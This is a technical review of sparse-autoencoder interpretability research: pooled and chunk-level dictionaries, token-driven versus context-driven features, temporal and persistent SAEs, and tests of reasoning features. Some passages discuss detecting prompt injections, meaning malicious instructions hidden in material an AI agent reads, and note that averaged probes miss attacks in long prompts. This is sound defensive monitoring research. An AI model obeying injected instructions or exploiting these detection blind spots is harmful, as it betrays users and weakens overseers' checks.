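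A similar problem affects steering vectors, which researchers often compute by subtracting one average hidden state from another. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) found that these vectors are much shorter than ordinary hidden states and lack the components that all hidden states share. Scaling the vectors up doesn't restore those components. A plain average of a passage's hidden states keeps the shared components, so the problem should be less severe, but the average still mixes the content of many tokens into one vector. An encoder trained to find about 128 features in a single token may have no good sparse code for that mixture.

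The last two rows of the table are attempts to cover both levels. The decoupled version trains one SAE on the average and another on each token's difference from it. The nested version is a single SAE in which half the features must reconstruct the average on their own, while all of them together reconstruct each token:

$$L = \sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}(x_t) \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert \bar{x} - \hat{x}_{\text{inner}}(\bar{x}) \rVert^2$$

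With $\alpha = 1$, the nested SAE reconstructs tokens almost as well as the ordinary SAE, but it reconstructs averages somewhat worse than the turn-averaged SAE. The decoupled version is worse at both, partly because it has to split its 128 active features between two dictionaries.

### Identifying a turn and describing it

To see which features are most informative about a turn, Der and colleagues listed the active features in each of 2,000 unseen turns. For the ordinary and nested dictionaries, they pooled each feature over the turn by taking the sum or maximum of its activations. They then gave the features' labels to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two main tests. In the first, the judge had to pick the right turn from ten candidates. In the second, it chose which of two lists more completely matched a summary of the turn. The summary, also written by Claude, had 24 fields, such as topic,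 tone, structure and intent.

| Features | Right turn identified | Description comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% |

Taking the maximum picks up rare, specific details, which make it easiest to tell one text from nine others. Averaging removes many of those details but gives a fuller description of the whole turn.

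One reply in the test set gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the answer is 88). The turn-averaged features included one labelled as incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary features covered only digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues chose this example by hand, and it doesn't show that the feature detects the mistake. The feature might fire on any answer to such a puzzle, and testing it on correct answers would help check this.

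The description result is less reliable than the identification result. The 87.9% win rate is an average over four opponents, two of which were weak; against the ordinary SAE's maximum, the turn-averaged features won 79.7% of the time. The win rate also depended on the judge. In a separate check, it was 83.1% with the judge used in the main tests but 62.7% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It fell to 49.1%, no better than chance, when the team supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control its format.

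As another check, the team compared labels and summary fields by the similarity of their text embeddings. Turn-averaged features came first again, but the rest of the order changed. The nested SAE with sums rose to second place and the ordinary SAE with the maximum fell to last. Only the top result is therefore consistent, and two aspects of the design may favour turn-averaged features. Most of the summary fields concern general properties of a turn, and the summaries had to avoid quoting or paraphrasing it. Some of the advantage may also come from the labels, which were based on whole turns for turn-averaged features but on texts with individual tokens marked for ordinary features.

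A further experiment suggests that ordinary dictionaries contain more high-level features than these lists show. Der and colleagues had the model answer questions with and without instructions to show a trait, such as sycophancy or a poetic style, and ranked features by how much more they fired when the trait was present. This method found relevant features in both dictionaries. For the poetic style, the ordinary SAE's top ten features all had labels about poetry. As in AxBench, comparing contrasting examples found features that another selection method had missed.

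### Long conversations and documents

Turn-averaged features make long conversations easier to analyse because each turn has one code. Der and colleagues used them in attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing the estimated influence of each feature on later features and the model's output. They estimated that a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens would need about 5,000 nodes over four layers, compared with 128,000 if every token had separate nodes.

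The smaller graph explains less of the model's computation. The nested SAE scored highest on both of the team's measures of completeness, and the turn-averaged SAE scored lowest. The team also altered features directly in 300 conversations to compare their estimated influences with their actual effects. The estimates matched the effects less closely for turn-averaged features than for the other two kinds.

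The turn-averaged dictionary seemed to work on documents about 150 times longer than its average training turn. For a 30,000-token paper on drawing grass in computer graphics, its top features included one for computer graphics, while the 128 features with the largest sums in the ordinary SAE did not. This comparison covers two documents chosen from about 50. Raw sums are also a weak baseline at this length, and dividing each sum by the feature's usual level would be a fairer test.

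The dictionary had a higher error on kinds of text it was not trained on. At layer 21, a version trained only on assistant turns had an error of 0.088 on assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns. Training on both lowered the error on user turns to 0.101.

### Averaging after encoding, with a memory

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the usual order but makes the averaging part of the dictionary. The encoder computes a coefficient $a_{t,j}$ for each token, and each feature then keeps a running average:

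$$h_{t,j} = \lambda_j\, h_{t-1,j} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_{t,j}$$

The decoder reconstructs the hidden state from these running averages. Training sets $\lambda_j$ separately for each feature. A feature with $\lambda_j = 0$ has no memory, while one with $\lambda_j = 0.99$ keeps half of a past value after 69 tokens. Training gave most features short memories and a few long ones.

A linear probe on the slowest features predicted a text's current subject nearly as well as a probe on features chosen using subject labels. Adding running averages to an ordinary SAE after training worked less well than learning the features and their memories together. Unlike a single average, the method gives a value at every token, so it shows roughly where a topic begins and ends.

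### Chunk-level SAEs

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues extended averaging from chat turns to ordinary text and asked a further question: what should the code of an average have to predict? They took pairs of neighbouring chunks, each 32 to 512 tokens long, from the same documents. The model processed each chunk separately, so neither could draw on the other. They trained three kinds of dictionary on the averages:

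| Dictionary | Input | What it must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk | average of one chunk | the same average |
| Cross-Chunk | average of one chunk | the average of the neighbouring chunk |
| Joint-Chunk | average of one chunk | both, using only half the features for the neighbour |

Mean-Chunk training still rewards encoding any wording or formatting that remains in the average. Those details do little to predict the next passage, so Cross-Chunk training should favour what the two passages share, such as their subject. The comparison dictionaries were a BatchTopK SAE and a temporal SAE, which encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar codes. All five dictionaries were the same size and used the same billion tokens of text.

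The team drew 1,000 random features from each dictionary and, for each feature, showed a language model ten texts on which it fired strongly. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a meaning or function and no simple rule about wording or format could explain the pattern. By this test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK features.

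The retrieval task was to find another chunk of the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks shared few words, so word matching helped little. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct chunk in its top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level dictionaries. The size of the gain is less surprising because Cross-Chunk was trained on a similar task.

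One test used scientific papers from eight fields and measured how many of each paper's ten nearest neighbours in the space of codes came from the same field. The share was 66.7% for BatchTopK, 66.6% for Mean-Chunk and 70.6% for Cross-Chunk. Averaging before encoding therefore brought no gain by itself in this test, and the improvement came from predicting the neighbouring passage.

### Detecting backtracking without its usual words

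Wang and colleagues also tested whether features detect a kind of reasoning when its typical words are missing. One example is backtracking, which means revising a plan after meeting an obstacle and often comes with words such as "wait". For each dictionary, they used labelled passages to choose a backtracking feature and set its threshold to give false alarms on at most 5% of unrelated documents. They then had a language model rewrite unseen passages to remove the cue words but keep the backtracking. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of these passages, while the features from the two token-level dictionaries each detected under 5%.

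The gap is large, but the test was harder for the token-level dictionaries. The rewrites also had to avoid words on which those dictionaries' features had fired, with no such adjustment for Mean-Chunk. Each passage's score was the highest value over all its tokens for the token-level dictionaries, but over only a few chunks for Mean-Chunk. This gave the token-level dictionaries more chances of a false alarm, so they probably needed higher thresholds.

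The team checked the second point by averaging the token codes within 128-token chunks before taking the maximum, then resetting the thresholds. BatchTopK's detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, while its rate of correctly rejecting passages with the cue words but no backtracking rose by 24 points. The temporal SAE's results changed by at most five points. However, the team kept the features chosen under the old rule. Choosing them again under the new rule would show more clearly whether the token-level dictionaries lack a good backtracking feature.

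*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) divides a model's reasoning into steps instead of chunks and gives each step its own code. The decoder can also use the earlier steps when it reconstructs the text of the current one, so the code only needs to hold what that step adds.

### Dictionaries for text embeddings

An older approach starts from text embeddings, which already represent a whole text as one vector. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) trained a network to compress each sentence into a vector of 500 numbers, then represented each vector as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of 2,000. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu et al., 2024) trained TopK SAEs on OpenAI embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts from astrophysics and computer science papers.

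To test the features, GPT-4o labeled each one from the five abstracts that activated it most, and GPT-4o-mini used the label to predict whether the feature would fire on other abstracts. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics, depending on the dictionary, and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science. The correlation was lower for larger dictionaries, probably because their narrower features are harder to describe. Some features covered properties of a whole text, such as humorous writing or criticism of a theory.

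Researchers still use this approach to explain search results. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applies SAEs to the embeddings of a search model. *Xetrieval* (2026) uses one dictionary for queries and documents, so that the features a query and a document share can help explain why they match.

These dictionaries need no pooling rule because the embedding model has already combined the tokens, but they cannot recover information that the model discarded. Clavié and colleagues' search engine reduces this loss by encoding every token before summing the results.

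### The price of one code per passage

When a passage is averaged before encoding, each feature has one value for the whole passage, which doesn't show which words produced it. Some of this information can be recovered by ranking the tokens by how much they contributed, because a feature's pre-activation on the average is the mean of its pre-activations on the individual tokens. This works even with a turn-averaged dictionary that reconstructs single tokens badly. Experiments are needed to tell whether the highest-ranked tokens are the ones a reader would pick.

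Brief details are harder to recover. Averaging dilutes them, which is also why mean-pooled probes missed attacks in very long prompts. The encoder then keeps only about 128 features for the whole passage, so those for a brief detail may be left out. Averaging is therefore a poor choice for finding a single dangerous request or a name mentioned once.

The result also depends on where one divides the text. Encoding the average of all four toy tokens gives feature 2 a value of 0. If one splits the text in half, the second half has an average of $(0.95, 0.7)$, which gives feature 2 a value of 0.2. If the boundary moves one token later, feature 2's highest value in either part is only 0.03. Chat turns have natural boundaries, but their lengths may range from a single word to a long essay. For chunks of fixed length, a simple precaution is to shift all the boundaries by half a chunk and check whether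 the feature still fires.

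## Whether features respond to words or to context

Using a feature to detect sarcasm or flattery assumes that the feature responds to what the text means at that point, and not only to the current word. Causal attention makes this possible, because it brings information from earlier tokens into the hidden state from which the feature is computed, but it doesn't guarantee that the feature will use that information.

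If the assumption fails, pooling has little to offer. Suppose a feature's value depends only on the current token, so that $f_{t,j} = g_j(w_t)$ for some function $g_j$. The sum over a text is then

$$a_j(s) = \sum_t g_j(w_t) = \sum_w n_w(s)\, g_j(w)$$

where $n_w(s)$ is the number of times token $w$ occurs in the text. This is a weighted word count. The maximum is no better, since it only reports the highest-scoring token on a fixed list. Anyone with the list could get the same scores without running a language model.

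### Features that a single token activates

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied a public dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They ran each token in the vocabulary through the model with only the start token before it and recorded which features fired. A single token was enough to activate 76% of the features. They then used these results to predict which tokens activate each feature. For 39% of the features in this group, the prediction matched the feature's top token, and for 66% it matched at least one of its tokens. These are about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary.

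The other 24% of features need more than one token to activate. A minority of the dictionary's features did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm describe these as semantically more interesting. In larger dictionaries, fewer individual tokens activate each feature.

A feature can fire on a word by itself and still respond to context, so the 76% figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the features ignore context. A good feature for dogs should fire on the word "dog" by itself, but it might also fire on "it barked at the postman", which this test would not reveal. Showing that a feature ignores context requires testing the same token in different contexts and getting the same value each time.

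Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used a much stricter definition. They required one complete word to account for at least 12 of a feature's 20 strongest activations, with the highest value well above the second highest. Only 364 features in the 12 layers of GPT-2 small qualified, 91% of them in the first layer. That is 0.12% of all 294,912 features, but the paper reports 1.48% because it divides by the number of features in one layer. The paper's figures for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, calculated the same way, are lower, at 0.47% and 0.14%.

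These counts are probably too low. Taken literally, the definition excludes a feature that fires equally strongly on every "dog", because its top two values would be too close together. Allowing word fragments as well as complete words raises the GPT-2 count from 364 to 4,227. In a family of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features met the same definition, but a different method, comparing feature directions with the model's token vectors, identified 2,872 single-token features.

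Neither study measures features that fire on a few related words regardless of context, which is the case that matters most for reading text.

### Testing supposed reasoning features

A feature that responds only to words can still detect text about dogs fairly well, because such text uses distinctive words. Reasoning has no distinctive vocabulary, although written reasoning often includes words like "wait" and "therefore". Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by comparing worked solutions with other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features chosen this way respond to the reasoning or to its typical words.

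They took reasoning texts from a set of difficult maths problems with detailed solutions and from a broader set of questions with written-out reasoning. The other texts came from the Pile. They cut each text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's maximum value in it. For each feature, they calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average maximums for the two kinds of text divided by their pooled standard deviation. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates.

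The next step was token injection. For each candidate feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted three of them into texts that contained no reasoning. They put the tokens at the front, scattered them through the text or replaced random words with them. They also tried short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. For the maths texts, the table shows the largest effect any method had on each candidate.

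| Model and layer | Large effect ($d \ge 0.8$) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

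In the 14 main setups, which used Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, 45% to 90% of candidates showed at least a small effect. The average $d$ from injection ranged from 0.52 to 1.47 across setups, while the average difference between reasoning texts and other texts was 0.68 to 1.04. A few inserted words therefore had roughly the same effect as real reasoning. When the paper compared injection methods for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, putting the tokens at the front had the largest effect for about 70% of features, but even the largest effect was negligible for more than half of the candidates in that setup.

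The Gemma 2 models were less sensitive. Injection gave an average $d$ of 0.21 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.76 for real reasoning texts, so the inserted words account for only part of the difference. The cause of the lower sensitivity is unclear because the models, layers and dictionaries all differ.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much of each candidate reasoning feature's total activation came from its 30 strongest tokens. In the main setups, between 30% and 78% of candidates got more than half of their activation from those tokens. This would be unremarkable for a feature for dogs, but a feature for reasoning should not depend so heavily on 30 tokens.

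### What remained after rewriting

Some candidate features did not react to injected tokens. For each of these, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro examples of texts that activated the feature and had it guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning to change its wording but keep its meaning. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above half its highest value on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that value.

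In the main setups, none of the 248 features tested this way was classified as a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini labeled 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something else. Many fired on phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". Another 80 features from the Gemma 2 models also failed, so the features that resisted token injection in those models did not meet this standard either.

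The false negatives are the more damaging result, because a feature that nearly stops activating when the same reasoning is reworded is mostly responding to the wording. However, the search stopped once it had found three errors of each kind, so it shows that errors exist but not how common they are. A feature that was right 95% of the time could still fail. Running the same procedure on a feature for an ordinary concept, such as dogs, would show whether any feature can pass.

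Choosing candidate features by comparing maths solutions with the Pile will also pick out features for mathematical notation, because the two differ in subject and format as well as in reasoning. The results are strong evidence against using simple contrast to find reasoning features, but weaker evidence that the dictionaries contain none. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning might be spread over many features.

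*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) found a similar problem in features selected by comparing classes defined by a reward signal. One of the two features it examined fired on words such as "think", "remember" and "must", and the paper does not claim that either feature causes reasoning. In contrast, the backtracking feature that Wang and colleagues found in a dictionary trained on chunk averages still detected most backtracking passages that lacked the usual cue words. This suggests that part of the problem comes from how ordinary dictionaries learn.

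### Why training favours words

An ordinary dictionary learns from one hidden state at a time, and a large share of those states come from common words. Dooms and Wilhelm note that some short token sequences occur over a million times more often than others in typical training text. A feature for a common word reduces the total error each time the word appears, while a feature for a rare combination of distant clues helps only occasionally. As expected, the dictionary reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones.

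Hidden states also depend heavily on the most recent tokens, partly because the model has to predict the next one. When Dooms and Wilhelm gave GPT-2 only the last three tokens of a text, the final hidden state was generally close to the one from the full text. In a comparison of 38,000 prompts, the state from the last token alone was often nearly the closest match among the states from all single tokens. This ranking is better evidence of the dependence than closeness is, because any two hidden states share a large component.

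Ma and colleagues add an argument about sparsity. Suppose a hidden state during reasoning contains a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", with strength $a$, and a part that varies from text to text. The varying part is spread randomly and evenly over $n$ other directions, with a typical total size of $b$. Assume a perfect dictionary with one feature per direction, and an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$. The penalty shrinks the cue's coefficient to $a - \lambda/2$, as in the earlier example. The component along each of the other directions has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{n}$, and the code drops it whenever it is below $\lambda/2$.

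If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8. With $n = 4$, each other direction has a typical size of 0.5, and the code keeps about half of the squared size of the variable part. With $n = 100$, the typical size is 0.1, and the code keeps about 1%. In that case, the code retains the cue but loses almost everything else about the reasoning, even though the dictionary has the right directions. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

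The even spread is an important assumption. Some steps in real reasoning are probably common enough to stand out, and a dictionary could give them their own features. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments and do not claim that it fully describes training.

### The independence assumption

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make a more general argument about the training loss. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is a sum with one term per token:

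$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_{t,j} \Big)$$

Finding the codes that minimise this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under a statistical model. In that model, the squared error measures how well the codes fit the hidden states, and the penalty expresses what one believes about the codes in advance:

$$P(f_1, \dots, f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda \sum_j f_{t,j}}$$

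This probability is a product of identical factors, one per token, so it treats the codes as independent draws from a single distribution. Under this assumption, knowing that a text is about dogs at one token doesn't help predict the code at the next. The assumption also implies that the number of concepts needed is about the same everywhere in a text. Shuffling the tokens would not change the loss, and many groups do shuffle them.

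Real hidden states violate both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of hidden states at each position, roughly the number of independent ways they vary. It grew steadily over the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data made to have the same statistics at every position. They also found that a weighted sum of the previous 500 hidden states could explain up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of this would occur by chance, because 500 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would explain about 22% of the variance of a random vector. The paper's comparison with a baseline is therefore essential.

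Limiting each code to a fixed number of active features causes problems when hidden states vary in more directions than that number. Suppose the hidden states around some point vary in three directions, but each code can have only two active features. Any two features span only a plane, so different parts of the region need different pairs to approximate the hidden states accurately. Two almost identical hidden states can then have different active features. Lubana and colleagues prove a general version of this, which suggests that a feature may switch off even though the model still represents the concept.

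Ordinary training doesn't directly reward features for staying active over a passage, but it may still produce them. Every hidden state already contains context, and a feature for the topic of a passage reduces the error at every token in that passage. The practical question is how many such features training produces.

### Giving each token its own baseline

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to stop the dictionary from spending features on individual tokens. They add a table with one learned vector per token, $u(w)$, to the reconstruction:

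$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}} f_t + b_{\text{dec}} + u(w_t)$$

Each vector in the table starts as the hidden state of its token when only the start token precedes it. The table supplies what can be predicted from the token alone, so the features can mainly represent what context adds. The encoder is unchanged, so reading a feature works as before.

On GPT-2, these dictionaries reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features and trained six to ten times faster. Fewer than 5% of their features fired on any single token. In a blind rating of 20 features per dictionary, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK. With so few features, this rating is only a rough indication. The gain in reconstruction also held in a brief test on Pythia-1.4B, but neither model is large.

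### Separating what context predicts

Lubana and colleagues go further with temporal feature analysis, which divides each hidden state into a part that earlier states can account for and a part that is new. An attention step compares the current state with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of codes computed from the earlier states. This average is the predictable code $z_{p,t}$. The method subtracts its reconstruction from the hidden state and applies an ordinary sparse encoder to what remains, which gives the novel code $z_{n,t}$:

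$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z_{p,t})\big), \qquad \hat{x}_t = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

Here $D$ is the matrix of dictionary directions. Only the novel code has to be sparse. The independence assumption still applies to the novel code, but the full code can now be correlated from one token to the next.

On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was about as good as with BatchTopK, with the same error on web text (0.139), slightly lower error on stories and slightly higher error on program code. To see what the sparse codes captured, the team split the hidden states into slow and fast changes with equal energy, then scored how similar each code was to each part, from 0 to 1.

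| Code | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary dictionaries | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

Ordinary dictionaries capture both fast and slow changes, but favour the fast ones. When the team clustered a story's tokens by their ordinary codes, tokens of the same word, such as "and", were grouped together. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events.

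Another of the paper's tests is less convincing. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, and Lubana and colleagues report that the predictable codes reflect this reading while ordinary codes reflect the misleading one, in which it is a noun. But the model has not read past "man" at that point, so its hidden state there is identical to the one in "The old man smiled", and the code can't depend on the words that follow.

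Much of the predictable part also seems to have little to do with the particular text. On web text, it makes up about 80% of the length of the reconstruction but explains only 17% of the variance, while the novel part explains 66%. This is probably because the predictable part absorbs the component that all hidden states share.

The main drawback for someone who wants to read single features is that the predictable code isn't sparse, so it doesn't give a short list of active features. The sparse part behaves much like an ordinary dictionary. The attention step is also large, adding about a billion parameters for a dictionary of 16,384 features, according to *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*.

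### Rewarding agreement between neighbours

The temporal SAE keeps a sparse code for every token but changes the training loss. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assign 20% of the features to a high-level group, which must reconstruct the hidden state as well as it can on its own. The other 80% fill in what is missing. A further term applies only to the high-level codes $z$:

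$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z_t,\, z_{t-1})}}{\sum_i e^{s(z_t,\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, and $i$ runs over all the texts in the training batch, including the token's own. (The full loss also includes a symmetric counterpart of this term.) The term is small when a token's high-level code is more similar to the previous token's code in the same text than to codes from other texts. Without the comparison with other texts, the features could minimize the loss by staying constant everywhere.

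To measure the effect of this comparison, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the term with a plain penalty on the difference between neighbouring codes. They trained classifiers on five features at a time from a dictionary for Pythia-160M. Performance fell by 0.07 for identifying the subject of an exam question and by 0.10 for identifying which question a token came from, but rose by 0.01 for parts of speech. Pairing each token with a random earlier token instead of its neighbour raised performance by 0.11 for question identification but lowered it by 0.10 for parts of speech, so a change that helps features capture context can make them worse at capturing grammar.

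In the team's own tests, reconstruction was slightly worse than with BatchTopK, explaining 75% of the variance on Gemma-2-2B rather than 76%. When the team joined unrelated texts together, the high-level features switched on and off near the boundaries. Some kept firing in the next text, possibly because the model retains earlier content. A feature's high value on a passage may therefore reflect the passage before it.

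In Wang and colleagues' test, the temporal SAE's backtracking feature missed nearly all the passages without cue words. Training features to agree across neighbouring tokens may therefore not be enough to stop them from depending on particular words.

### Learning a timescale for each feature

A temporal SAE fixes in advance how many features should change slowly. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by giving each feature a running average with its own learned memory. These results from the paper compare its method on Gemma-2-2B with others trained on the same amount of text. The label score measures how well a written description predicts a feature's activations.

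| Dictionary | Variance explained | Features that ever fire | Label score, all features | Slow features | Fast features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 73% | 92% | 0.87 | – | – |
| Temporal | 70% | 75% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Persistent | 73% | 91% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The "slow" features are the high-level group in the temporal SAE and the 1% of features with the longest memories in the persistent SAE. The persistent SAE reconstructs hidden states as well as BatchTopK, but its decoder uses running averages, which have more nonzero entries than the code for one token. With only 20 entries per token, its reconstruction quality stayed within the range of the ordinary dictionaries.

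The slow features are the hardest to label. Their encoder coefficients occur relatively often at punctuation and conjunctions, while those of fast features occur relatively often at nouns. Someone who judges a slow feature by the words it fires on might dismiss it as a comma detector, even though its running average tracks the subject of the text.

The paper also tested slow features on prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The team trained a classifier to recognise an injection at the last token of the suspicious material, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary dictionaries worked best at the start but fell towards chance at later tokens, while slow features kept more of the signal.

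Some of that advantage is automatic, because a running average with the longest memory the paper allows ($\lambda_j = 0.999$) retains 70% of an old value after 350 tokens, even if the model no longer represents the injection. An ordinary feature's maximum over all tokens so far would never fade, so it would be a useful baseline. The paper has better evidence that slow features play a role in the model. Pushing hidden states along their directions changed the model's answer about whether an injection had occurred more than pushing along the other directions did.

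### Features that respond to meaning

Ordinary dictionaries contain some features whose activity no list of words could reproduce. A clear example is a feature for addition in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found that it fires on the function name "bar" when the code defines "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when the code defines it as multiplying them. It also fires when "bar" calls another function that adds. The token is the same in each case, so the difference must come from context.

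Another feature responds to errors in code. It fires on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs, which share no characteristic word. Other features track position in a list regardless of what the list contains. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text.

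Features can also reflect facts that a text leaves out. The prompt about the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball activates features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers without naming either. In another prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and a sadness feature is active at the words "John feels". Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. The example also doesn't show that the Lakers feature responds to context, because the name "Bryant" might activate it in any text. Putting the name into unrelated texts would test this.

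Texts that share meaning but no tokens provide more systematic evidence. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian, which has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet. The two versions of a sentence share no tokens, yet in Gemma models they activated highly overlapping sets of features, with far more overlap than expected by chance. The overlap grew with model size, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

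Karne also found that changing the script altered the features less than paraphrasing within one script did. Karne interprets this as a sign that features depend more on meaning than on spelling. But a feature that depended only on meaning should barely change under a good paraphrase. The result fits equally well with features that respond to particular words in either script.

Comparing an English sentence with a Russian paraphrase is a stricter test, since the two differ in script, language and wording. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared such pairs among 300 sentences in Gemma-3-27B and found that they still shared features. Language mattered more than script, as texts in different languages but the same script had an average overlap of 0.50, lower than for texts that differed only in script. Many features are specific to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders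 Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found these features mostly in middle and late layers, and used them to identify languages about as accurately as fastText, a standard tool.

These findings are compatible with the results on token-driven features because the studies looked at different features. Dooms and Wilhelm studied a whole dictionary for a small, old model. Ma and colleagues studied features selected by a particular contrast, and Templeton and colleagues picked impressive examples from millions of features in a much larger model. Wang and colleagues classed 17.2% of a random sample of BatchTopK features for Qwen3.5-9B as high-level, which is the closest thing to an estimate for a typical feature in a recent model.

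A published feature may therefore respond to a word or to its context, but testing it on a few sentences can often show which. For a dog feature, one could try "She bought a hot dog at the stadium" and "The spaniel barked at the postman". A feature tied to the token "dog" should fire only on the first, and a feature for the animal only on the second. If the feature fires on both, it may respond to several words associated with dogs, and the next test could describe a dog without using "dog", "spaniel" or "barked".

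## Whether an activation shows that a concept is present

A feature that responds to context can still be a poor detector of the concept in its label. If a feature is labeled "dogs", concluding from a high activation that a text is about dogs relies on the feature's precision, and concluding from a zero that dogs are absent relies on its recall. A feature can have high precision and low recall, or the reverse.

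### Reading a feature as a classifier

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, list four assumptions behind this kind of reading. FADE is their framework for testing how well a feature matches its label, and it assumes that:

- a concept is either present in a text or absent from it;
- the concept is rare in ordinary text, though a large corpus contains some examples;
- a feature that encodes the concept has much higher values on texts with the concept than on texts without it;
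- changing the feature's value changes how often the concept appears in the model's output.

They accept that these assumptions will not always hold and call them necessary simplifications. If every text either has the concept or lacks it, every text has a correct label. If the feature also activates much more strongly on texts with the concept, a threshold on its activation can be used to predict whether each text has it. One can then compare the predictions with the labels, as for any classifier.

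Many concepts come in degrees, however, so some texts have no correct label. Puri and colleagues have a language model rate each text as 0 (concept absent), 1 (partly expressed) or 2 (clearly expressed), and they discard the 1s. When they compared raters, GPT-4o gave 24,766 texts a 1 and 19,716 a 2, so discarding the 1s would remove more than half the texts with any trace of the concept. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the 0s and 79% of the 2s, but on only 45% of the 1s. A good score on the remaining texts applies only to clear cases, and ordinary text has many unclear ones.

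Researchers can use random texts as examples without the concept when the concept is rare. Suppose instead that the concept is formal writing and 40% of random texts are formal. A perfect feature for formality ranks a formal example above every informal random text, but above a formal random text only half the time on average. Its AUROC is therefore $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, although it makes no mistakes.

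No threshold can prevent false alarms if a feature activates just as strongly on something other than the concept, or prevent misses if it activates on only some examples of the concept. These failures have different causes, and a test for one often can't detect the other.

### Several meanings in one feature

A single feature can fire on unrelated things, even though researchers build dictionaries to separate meanings. If the feature's label names only one of those things, its activations on the others are false positives.

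*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a way to find the other meanings. For each feature or neuron, PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by mean activation, sorts them into five clusters of similar texts, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each cluster. OpenAI marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic" in 2023, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

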